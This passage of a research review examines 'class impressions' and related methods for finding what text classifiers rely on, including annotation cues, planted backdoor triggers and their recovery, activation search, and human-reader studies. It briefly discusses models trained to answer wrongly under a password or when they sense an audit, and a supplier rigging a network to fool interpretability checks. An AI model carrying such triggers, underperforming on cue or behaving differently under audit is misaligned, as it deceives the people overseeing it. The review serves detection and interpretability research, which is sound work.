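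They rewrote 300 SNLI premises, 50 for each possible change of label. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had classified correctly, because these were most likely to contain cues. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get nearly all of the new pairs wrong. RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six changes. A bag-of-words model given both sentences got only 16% right overall.

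The exception was the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa scored 42% and often still predicted neutral. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details or purposes, and the model may have treated these as signs of neutrality even after the new premise confirmed them. Such pairs may also be harder in general, because the premise has to support every detail.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good score without the premise is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a model trained on both sentences ignores the premise. We think their evidence rules out the strongest reading of Singla and colleagues' claim, at least for RoBERTa. ESIM, an older model, might rely more on the hypothesis, but its accuracy on the Hard part of SNLI suggests that it also uses the premise.

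Elazar and colleagues found that how much models rely on the premise depends on the dataset. They replaced each premise with one from another randomly chosen pair, which should nearly always make the correct label neutral (or "not entailment", if there are only two labels). They then counted how often models changed an original prediction of entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, models did so in 97% to 100% of cases. On MultiNLI, they did so in only 47% to 82%, so they often kept a label that the new premise didn't support.

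They left out SNLI because the method doesn't work well on it. Its premises are photo captions, many of them about a man or a woman, and readers assume that both sentences describe the same person. A random premise therefore often contradicts the hypothesis instead of being unrelated to it. Neutral was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs in a sample of 50.

A more recent paper, *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025), does use SNLI. It replaced every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa still gave the original label for 51.4% of a sample from the Easy part of the test set, compared with 28.1% for the Hard part and 33.3% for guessing, so it uses cues in the hypothesis. With the real premises, it scored 98.9% on Easy examples and 83.1% on Hard ones, so much of its accuracy even on Easy examples depends on the premise.

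These results fit together if a model adds up evidence from both sources. Suppose a positive score means contradiction and a negative score means entailment. Comparing the two sentences adds 3 if they conflict and subtracts 3 if they agree. "Sleeping" in the hypothesis adds 2, and "nobody" adds 5. If the premise shows a man napping on a bench, "the man is sleeping" scores −1, so the model correctly predicts entailment. If it shows him playing football, the score is 5, and the model correctly predicts contradiction. This model would pass Srikanth and Rudinger's test on such pairs.

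But if we add "nobody" to an entailed hypothesis with no other cues, the score rises from −3 to 2, and the prediction changes to contradiction. The same model would therefore fail the insertion test. "Nobody" could also appear in its class impression for contradiction. The impression would then correctly show a strong association, but it wouldn't show that the premise decides the label in most ordinary pairs.

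## Tests in which the cue is planted or removed

Adding "nobody" to a hypothesis can change a model's prediction, but this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the word. Scoring the words of a real sentence doesn't prove it either, because different scoring methods give different results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film review in which one common method gives "eastwood" the highest score and two others give it the lowest. To tell which method is right, we need to know in advance which words the model relies on, or have an independent way to check. Researchers have therefore removed suspected cues from ordinary text to see whether predictions change, and have planted cues in training data so that they know what a model has learned.

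### Sufficient and necessary words

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) uses a common definition of cause, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. One way to apply this to a classifier is to look for the smallest edit that changes the label. If the classifier labels "I loved the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, then changing the verb changed the label. But the edit changes the sentiment as well as the word, so it can't show whether the model responds to "loved" in particular or to praise in general. A stricter test would replace "loved" with wording that is still positive.

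Let's call a word sufficient if adding it changes the prediction, and necessary if removing it without changing the text's meaning changes the prediction. Joshi and colleagues used similar terms for a word's effect on the correct label, but here we use them for its effect on the model's prediction.

The same word can pass the planting test and fail the removal test. Suppose a sentiment model adds 2 to the logit for each word of praise. Adding "enthralling" to a text with a logit of zero raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.88. Removing it from a review with three other words of praise lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.998. The word changes the logit by 2 both times, but in the review the other three words are enough to keep the probability close to 1.

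At best, the words in a class impression are sufficient, and perhaps only in the odd string that the search produced.

### Editing cues out of real examples

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test whether cues are necessary. They don't study class impressions, but their method could check the words in one. It works as follows:

1. Show a language model, GPT-4o, small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python code. One rule, for instance, is true if the hypothesis contains "not", "never", "no" or another word from a list.
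2. Repair faulty rules, drop duplicates, and run the rest on 5,000 examples. Keep the rules that go with one label significantly more often than chance, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.
3. Look at examples that have the cue but a different correct label. Keep the cue if the classifier predicts the cue's label there unusually often.
4. Have GPT-4o edit real examples so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code checks the rule, and another language model checks the label.
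5. Compare the classifier's probability for the cue's label before and after the edit. The classifier counts as relying on the cue if the average fall is statistically significant and exceeds three percentage points.

On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical filters reduced them to ten. Ravuru and Srivastava measure each cue's strength by its odds ratio, the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it. When the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no", 83% of pairs are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction are 0.83 / 0.17, or about 4.9. For other pairs the odds are about 0.5, which gives a ratio of about 10.

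In all three training runs of each model, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The table shows six of the cues, and the changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
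| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" in one sentence and "nothing" in the other | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

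Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. This is probably true, but the row is weak evidence for it. With only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one in three chance, by their estimate, of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation, which passed easily with 421 pairs. Also, nearly every example that fits the last rule fits the one above it, which BERT does rely on.

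The cues that only BERT uses are better evidence of what a classifier has learned. For the rule that begins with "there", the same 78 edits clearly changed BERT's output but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's, although both models learned from the same data.

Class impressions could reveal only some of these cues. Three of BERT's nine cues concern how many words the two sentences share, which could appear in an impression only as words repeated in both halves. Another is the relative length of the sentences, which an impression is unlikely to reveal. The other five involve particular words, such as "no" and "never".

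### How far to trust the edits

In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, and the rule for negation no longer matches, but only because its list includes "can't" and not "cannot". A model that responds to negation in general would hardly change its prediction, so the test would understate the model's reliance on the cue.

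Other problems make the effects look too large. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 98 removed the cue and 94 kept the correct label. Most failures were entailments or contradictions that had moved towards neutral, and a good model should become less confident about those. If an example has several cues, the edit removes them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of each one. Rewording a sentence may also slightly lower a model's confidence, whatever the cue. Edits of similar size that leave the cue in place would measure this effect.

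Retraining gives some independent support. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with methods meant to reduce its use of the cues. The best method raised its accuracy on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

### Sentiment words and insults

For sentiment, the filters selected ten cues each from SST and IMDB (the Large Movie Review Dataset). Nearly all were lists of sentiment words, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible". Five SST cues and eight IMDB cues were common enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Removing them while keeping the sentiment changed the probability by an average of 0.26 points on SST and 0.67 points on IMDB.

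Yet adding a sentiment word can have a large effect. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried about 30,000 tokens on Flan-T5-small, a small language model they had trained to classify IMDB reviews with 92% accuracy. They put each token after the review and the question about its sentiment. When they added "awful" to positive reviews, the average probability of "positive" was only 8 percentage points higher than that of "negative".

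The two results are consistent, though the comparison is loose because they come from different models. A typical IMDB review is over 200 words long and contains many signs of its sentiment, so removing one strong word makes little difference, even though adding one can shift the prediction. The words in a sentiment impression could therefore affect the model's predictions and still fail the removal test.

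Ravuru and Srivastava explain the sentiment result differently. They say that sentiment words, unlike negation in NLI, express what the task measures. In an appendix, they describe these words as correlations that models "have learned to ignore". That description is too strong, because a model can use a word without needing it. The sentiment experiment also covers only one training run of one model.

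Their results on toxic comments also count against this explanation. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue. Insults are surely part of what that task measures, but removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Redundancy may explain the difference. As Bastings and colleagues point out, a single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas the label of a review depends on its overall sentiment.

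In CivilComments, too, a list of the strongest words can miss cues that a classifier relies on. Its annotators recorded whether comments mention any of eight identity groups, including Muslims, Christians and Black people. The ten words with the highest PMI for toxicity are all insults and identify none of these groups. Ravuru and Srivastava's ten cues cover all the groups except "male" and "female", and the edits that removed all ten together showed that BERT relied on them.

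We expect a class impression for "toxic" to look much like the PMI list, since insults probably raise the score most. The impression could easily leave out the names of groups, even if the model wrongly flags harmless comments that mention them.

### Planting a rule in the training data

With a natural cue, even a careful edit leaves some doubt about what the model has learned. Bastings and colleagues reduce this doubt by adding invented tokens to real datasets. They make copies of some examples, insert the tokens and set the labels by a rule, which makes the dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

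- One token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by the order in which they appear.

For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into other examples without changing the labels, so that neither token is informative by itself.

They then check that the model has learned the rule. On new examples that contain the tokens, it should be almost perfectly accurate, while a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. The models trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7%, and the comparison models scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the planted rule.

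Bastings and colleagues used these models to test methods that score the words of an existing text. One such method multiplies each word's embedding by the gradient, much like the estimate that ranks replacements in the search for class impressions. In LSTM models, it always ranked a single planted token first. In BERT, it did so in only 29% to 59% of examples, depending on the dataset. Scoring words by the length of the gradient alone worked far better for BERT and put at least 87% of the planted tokens at the top of the ranking for every rule and dataset. In LSTMs, it usually found only one token of a planted pair.

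These results concern words already in a text, so they don't directly measure the search for class impressions. They are another reason to test many candidates on the real model, especially with BERT. They also show that success on one architecture or with one simple cue may not carry over to others.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, looked for a planted rule across a whole dataset. In their version of SST, two invented words together made a review negative, whatever else it contained. They took the test examples that BERT labelled negative, described each by the scores of its five most important words, and sorted them into three clusters. One cluster consisted of exactly the 227 examples that contained the planted pair.

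Clustering BERT's own summary vectors worked just as well, so the perfect cluster is not evidence for word scores in particular. PMI did much worse. One of its clusters contained 226 of the 227 examples, but those examples made up only 22% of the cluster.

The word scores had a clearer advantage on real IMDB reviews, at least 12% of which give a rating such as "3 / 10". Clustering by word scores put half of the sampled reviews with ratings into one cluster, which contained almost no other reviews. Clustering by summary vectors produced no such cluster. PMI also missed the cue, because "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. The search for a class impression might miss it too, because the cue consists of several tokens.

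### Recovering words planted by an attacker

Research on backdoors offers a larger set of models with planted words. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger phrase to some training examples and gives those examples a label they choose. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains the phrase. Defenders want to detect such models, and some also try to recover the phrase.

Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, do this without real text, which makes their method the closest of these to class impressions. They train a second network to make small changes to nonsense sentences so that the classifier switches to another label. They penalize variety so that the network tends to make the same additions to every sentence, because a trigger should work in any sentence. They tested the method on 240 models with backdoors, covering sentiment, hate speech, news topics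 and fake news.

| Words in the planted phrase | Models | At least one word recovered | Whole phrase recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A recovered word isn't always easy to recognise. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", the method found only "stuffed", in the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful". A reader who didn't know the trigger would have no good reason to pick out the middle word. Phrases made of natural words, such as "delicious wonderful perfect", also caused false alarms in three clean models of restaurant reviews. When Azizi and colleagues built triggers from very common words, the method recovered any of them in only 62 of 150 models.

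*LMSanitator* (2023) cites later tests in which T-Miner was less than 60% accurate at telling backdoored models from clean ones on large Transformers, the model family that includes BERT.

According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes a US government research programme, a rival method called PICCOLO adds a weighted mixture of words to real sentences and adjusts the weights until the sentences change label. The mixture is like those in the Gumbel-softmax method. PICCOLO's developers tested it on 3,839 models, about half of which had backdoors. But detecting a backdoor is easier than identifying its trigger. *CLIBE* (2024) reports that for one backdoor based on sentence structure, the words PICCOLO recovered often differed from the phrases typical of the planted examples.

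Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They planted the three-word phrase "Tell me seriously" in Flan-T5-small models trained on SST. They trained ten models for each of four ways of planting it, so each way gave 30 planted words to recover.

| Method | Words recovered out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Plain search on the class score | 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-softmax search | 0 to 2 |
| PICCOLO | 0 to 5 |
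| Universal trigger search | 4 to 11 |
| Class-score search with a penalty on normal class features | 25 to 30 |

Li and colleagues developed the winning method and changed some settings of the others, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. But their analysis of one IMDB model shows why plain search can fail. Adding "Tell me seriously" to negative reviews made the average probability of "positive" 98.8 points higher than that of "negative", yet the phrase ranked only 1,892nd among three-word candidates. The top candidate, "rolls deeply eficient", had a lead of 99.9 points. A search for the maximum can therefore miss the planted phrase when natural praise scores slightly higher.

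Plain search does better where natural words compete less with the planted token. Li and colleagues also planted the meaningless token "mb". On SST, plain search recovered it from at most one of ten Flan-T5-small models, but on a dataset of questions sorted by topic, plain search recovered it from all ten.

Their remedy is to minimise

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where z is the added text and M(z) is the average lead that the original labels keep over the chosen one. C(z) measures how far z moves the model's internal state in the direction that leads from real examples of other labels to real examples of the chosen label. Natural praise moves a negative review in that direction, and the trigger mostly doesn't. In the IMDB model, the penalty lifted "seriously" from 830th place among single tokens to second, while "Effective" dropped from first to 2,354th.

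This would be a difficult fix for class impressions. The penalty requires labelled examples, and the search took about 23 hours per model on one GPU. The search also missed all ten models whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because that phrase resembles natural praise. It might miss an annotation artefact like "sleeping" for the same reason. The word occurs in many ordinary contradictions, so the penalty could treat it as a normal feature of the class.

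### A test for class impressions

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) presents a benchmark based on this idea. Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors of three types in image classifiers and tested whether interpretability tools help people discover them. Sixteen tools that highlight parts of an existing image often failed, even on images that contained the trigger. They also tested seven methods that synthesise images from the model. They argue that such methods are needed because a tool tied to a particular dataset can reveal only the problems that appear in that dataset.

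Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of class impressions for text. The searches described above add words to an existing text, which may be nonsense, whereas a class impression is the whole input, so their recovery rates are only a rough guide to how well class impressions would do.

A direct test would take fairly little compute on models as small as those of Singla and colleagues. One could train 20 sentiment models on ordinary SST data and 20 on data with a planted cue, then use Bastings and colleagues' checks to confirm that the models learned the cue. The cues should include an invented token, a common word such as "film" that is paired with the positive label 90% of the time, and a rule that requires two words. T-Miner's results suggest that the search would find the invented token, but those of Li and colleagues suggest that it might return natural praise instead. A search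 that replaces one word at a time should have more trouble finding the two-word rule.

The main result would be how often the planted word appears in the altered models' impressions compared with the ordinary models' impressions. A thousand ten-word impressions contain 10,000 words, so a word from a vocabulary of 20,000 would appear about 0.5 times if the search chose words at random. Twenty appearances would be strong evidence that the search responds to the cue, although someone who read only a few impressions would probably miss it.

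One could then edit the most frequent impression words, planted or not, out of ordinary reviews without changing the sentiment. This would measure how many of the words in an impression the model's predictions depend on.

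## Search benchmarks and studies with human readers

A class impression is useful only if the search finds text that the model scores very highly and people can learn something about the model by reading it. Most tests of these two conditions have not used class scores. The search benchmarks mainly concern features inside language models, and the best studies with human readers concern image models. We therefore have to judge how far each result is likely to carry over to a text classifier.

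### Trading activation against fluency

The search for class impressions has no reason to prefer readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added one. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a text t that maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × (1/n) Σ_i [−log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1})]

f(t) is the activation of whatever the researcher is studying, n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. The average on the right is the text's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. λ sets how much fluency matters.

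Two texts that EPO found for one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B clearly show the effect of λ. The neuron responds strongly to phrases like "for example".

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | L with λ = 0.1 | L with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |

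The order changes when λ is about 0.66. Real passages of the same length have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, so the second text is about as predictable as normal writing.

No single λ suits every target, so EPO keeps eight texts, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 copies of each text and changes one token in each copy, using gradients to shortlist the replacements. It then keeps the best text for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one text and continues from it, which helps it escape dead ends.

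In one experiment, which is close to a search on a class score, Thompson and colleagues tried to make Pythia predict a chosen next word by maximising the lead of that word's logit over the highest logit of any other word. They had to ban the chosen word from the text because the search often repeated it, much as the impression of a linear model repeats its top word. For "dog", one fairly fluent result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which gave "dog" a lead of 0.97. The strongest result began "canine reading Bh triv" and gave a lead of 4.62. It is gibberish, but "canine" is a better clue to the target than anything in the fluent text.

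### How often the search succeeds

Most of the newer benchmarks use features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and many correspond to a single recognisable word, topic or style.

*ContextBench* includes 205 such features from Gemma and Llama models. Among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, EPO reached a higher activation than the best example from a training corpus for 95% of the features. GPT-4o, which received a description of each feature and the corpus examples, did so for 17%. The most successful variant of EPO, which freezes the tokens that contribute most and has another model rewrite some of the rest, beat plain EPO on 60% of the features.

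The upper limit of 9 is generous, since the "Longlowball" text would easily pass by Pythia's measure. Thompson and colleagues also searched for texts that push Pythia's internal state in random directions. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens of real text, but the scan did slightly better when they applied a stricter limit and kept only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6.

A search can beat the best corpus example and still miss the maximum. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly all the texts with activations above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many of those below 5 had nothing to do with examples. A single run that ended at 2.4 could have missed what the neuron responds to most.

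Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to make such failures rarer. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient-guided search for language models, which resembles the search for class impressions but picks positions at random. ADAPT starts by building texts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then alternates between replacing tokens based on gradients and based on the language model's predictions, and keeps three groups of texts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the others. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% and than EPO for 78.6%.

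GCG often falls short, partly because a token's gradient rank barely predicts whether substituting it will help. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from top-ranked tokens, so the ranking can still occasionally identify a very good one.

Chance affects the result even when the starting text is the same. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts, on 50 features chosen to be fairly hard. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same start was 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. For instance, if the highest activation in the dataset was 10, the worst run might end at 7 and the best at 9.

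The absence of a word from a few class impressions is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. Suppose a word has a strong effect on the classifier, but each run has a 20% chance of including it. Five independent runs would all miss the word 33% of the time, and it would take 14 runs to reduce that to below 5%. "Sleeping", for instance, is missing from the one impression for contradiction that Singla and colleagues printed, but appears in at least one of the others.

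The small classifiers that Singla and colleagues studied may be easier to search than Gemma, since the starting words mattered little in Wallace and colleagues' trigger searches. Reporting the final class score of every run would show whether this holds for class impressions.

More runs help little if the score doesn't indicate which changes bring the search closer to its target. *ContextBench* includes models trained to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password. EPO searched for text that raised the logits of wrong answers. It found the one-word password "flower" in about 5% of attempts, but never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". This is probably because part of a password has no effect, so no single replacement raises the score.

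Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. The search failed when it targeted the logits, but it worked nearly every time when it targeted a direction inside the model that separates audit prompts from ordinary ones. Finding that direction required examples of both kinds of prompt, which someone who has only the model would not have.

### Single neurons in BERT

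The least encouraging results come from BERT. After Poerner and colleagues had some success with the Gumbel-softmax search on a smaller network, Bäuerle and Wexler applied it to single neurons in BERT (*What does BERT dream of?*, 2020). They started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most and tried to increase the activation. One successful run raised it from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but they couldn't consistently match even the starting sentence's activation, and replacing a whole sentence worked less often than replacing one word.

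Bäuerle and Wexler traced one failure by trying every word in the vocabulary at a single position. "Hands" activated the neuron most, but the search had given it a low weight while still mixing many words, and couldn't recover it as the temperature fell. The search ended with a choice between the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. For another neuron, "for" had a large effect but words with similar embeddings did not, so there was probably no gradual path for the search to follow.

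Trying every word at each position would have avoided both problems. For a finished ten-token impression of BERT, this would take about 300,000 runs of the model, which is practical for a few impressions. It would show whether any single replacement could still improve the impression, though it could miss improvements that need two changes at once.

The same search worked much better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer. Baeumel and colleagues found a similar contrast between single neurons and groups. For each of 100 words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised one input vector for the whole group. The nearest real word to the optimised vector was the original word in 67% of cases with 250 neurons and in none with ten.

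They acknowledge that this may seem circular, because they used the word itself to choose the neurons. But a class score also depends on many neurons, so the failures on single neurons are weaker evidence against class impressions than they appear.

### Does fluency make the results easier to interpret?

*ContextBench* makes two main arguments for fluent text. The first is that a model is more likely to encounter it in use. This is hard to dispute, because a classifier's mistake on a readable sentence matters more to its users than a mistake on gibberish. The second argument, that fluent text reveals more about how the model works, is less obvious.

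Cardoso and colleagues tested whether it is at least easier to interpret. For each of 60 features, three raters, including one of the authors, saw one text from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty (λ = 1), and one from ADAPT. They rated each text from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples of the feature).

The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, texts with a higher activation relative to the best dataset example tended to get better ratings (r = 0.645). In a separate test, stronger penalties led to lower activations. These results suggest that improving the search is more useful than making its results fluent.

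The raters in this experiment had already seen a written explanation of the feature and the real texts that activate it most. Their ratings therefore measure how well a text matches a known pattern. They don't show whether someone could discover the pattern from the text alone, which is what a reader of class impressions has to do. The correlation is also measured across different features, and a feature that responds to one specific word may be both easier to activate and easier to recognise.

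The experiment shows only that adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not help. Natural language may still be a useful guide, since ADAPT's texts got the best ratings, and ADAPT takes many of its tokens from the language model's predictions and applies a fluency penalty late in the search.

Related words may help a reader see what a model is responding to, even when the grammar is poor. In one *ContextBench* task, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and EPO had to edit a sentence so that the model would describe the plan as "rash" instead of "sound". The edited sentence was nonsense, but it contained "shingles", "fever" and "headache". These words show that the model was responding to the medical meaning of "rash". A reader who saw only the word "rash" would probably have taken it to mean "reckless".

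### What people learn from synthetic images

For images, researchers have directly measured whether people can use synthetic inputs to predict a model's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using units in the intermediate layers of Inception V1, a network trained to classify photos. These units respond to patterns such as stripes or parts of objects.

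In the main experiment, ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. The images were either synthetic or real photos. The participants then decided which of two new photos activated the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photos. With photos, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

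A second experiment with 23 people found a larger difference, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photos. People familiar with such networks did no better than others. With only one strongly activating image to learn from, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photos. This is another reason to show readers several class impressions, and perhaps some for the opposite label too.

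The test arguably favours photos, because the new images were also photos. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a network treats natural images. This is a fair answer for most uses, but it is less convincing for someone looking for a rare cue, because the available photos may not contain it.

Synthetic images should have a clearer advantage in showing which part of an image matters. If all the photos that activate a unit show whole dogs, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the eyes or the entire face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, recruited 323 people online to test this. Participants saw two copies of a photo that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible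 and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

| Images shown beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photos, partly blurred photos, or a mixture of photos and synthetic images | 66% to 67% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives did. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time without using any synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so the participants' low scores were probably not due to carelessness.

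Explanations based on extreme examples can also be too narrow. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), online raters judged which images contained the concepts that various automatic methods had assigned to neurons. The results suggest that methods using only the strongest activations give descriptions too specific to fit the weaker ones. The "example" neuron in Pythia presents the same problem, because the texts that activate it most strongly do little to explain why it also responds weakly to unrelated ones.

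### Readers of text

No published study appears to have tested whether people can predict a text classifier's behaviour after reading its class impressions. The nearest human test on text is in *SAEExplainer* (2026), where three annotators read a written description of a language model feature and chose which of two similar texts activated it. They averaged 43.67 out of 50 correct with descriptions from the best method and 31.67 with descriptions from another method, where guessing would give 25. People can therefore use a good description to tell which text activates a feature, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could do the same with a synthetic text instead of a description.

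A test for class impressions could borrow the design of Zimmermann and colleagues. Readers would see several impressions, several high-scoring real reviews, or nothing. They would then see a new review with two words marked, and say which word's removal would lower the class score more. The real reviews should come from a public source, not the training data, because someone who has only the model could still collect and score public reviews. If the impressions helped readers no more than these reviews did, there would be little reason to compute the impressions for this purpose.

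The newest work uses language models as readers. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text for a given direction inside the original model. They rewarded the copy when its text moved the original model's internal state in that direction. The copy's text was about as fluent as ordinary web text and matched the target states much better than the best passages from 10 million tokens of real text.

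They then tried 334 directions, each of which separates texts about one concept from other texts. The last layer of a classifier does something fairly similar. Another language model read eight texts for each direction and chose the concept from ten options. It was right 96% of the time with the generated texts and 61% with the best real passages. This is probably the most encouraging result for class impressions, and the same kind of training could in principle use a class score as the reward.

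However, a language model wrote worse descriptions of sparse autoencoder features when given generated texts than when given real passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that the generated texts are less varied, which may be part of the reason.

Their method also did badly with arbitrary cues. They trained small additions to the model that respond to a planted trigger, and gave the method the direction that detects it. At best, 69% of the generated texts named a trigger such as "Norway" or "violin", but none named a trigger that was a three-digit code. A spurious cue in a dataset may be as arbitrary as these codes.

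### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls an image network can make its visualisations depict almost anything. One method adds a small circuit to the unit for a class such as "feather", including a classifier that distinguishes real photos from synthetic images. The unit still responds to feathers in photos, but in synthetic images it responds to doughnuts, so the search produces a picture of a doughnut. Changing every class unit in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

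A similar trick should be possible in text, because most class impressions look nothing like real reviews. A dishonest supplier could train a detector of scrambled text, as Gupta and colleagues did, and use it to decide when to give a false score. Testing every replacement exactly can overcome misleading gradients but wouldn't help here, because the planted text really would have a high class score. Searching only among fluent texts would probably make the trick harder, which may be a better reason to require fluency than readability is.

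Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network. For each class, they compared the activations produced by a synthetic image with those produced by real photos of the class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photos of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photos of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low similarity in the middle layers is more surprising than in the earliest ones, because the middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good synthetic image of a cat should share with photos of cats. The earliest layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, so a difference there would be unsurprising.

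The units tested were the network's class outputs, so the test applies directly to class impressions of images. One could run the same check on BERT by comparing an impression for "positive" with real positive reviews at each layer. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

They also prove a limit on how well a reader can predict a model's other outputs from its extremes. Suppose a reader knows which inputs get the highest and lowest probability for a class, and that these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. If the reader guesses 0.5 for every other input, no guess will be wrong by more than 0.49. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller worst error, because another network can have the same extremes and behave quite differently everywhere else. For example, two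 sentiment models might both give their highest score to "enthrall" repeated five times, while one gives "a good film" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1.

Real networks may be much more predictable than the worst case this theorem describes. In Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, participants with only extreme synthetic images as a guide still chose the right photo 82% of the time.

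## Reconstructing training data from image and text models

Singla and colleagues describe class impressions as "reconstructed text sentences from a model's memory". The wording comes from research on images, where similar searches have produced recognisable faces of people in the training data. To judge whether it also suits text, we need to know whether such a search can recover a real training example or only what the examples of a class have in common.

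### Pictures of a class

The search used by Simonyan and colleagues, which raises the logit S_c of a chosen class while penalising large pixel values, looks for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

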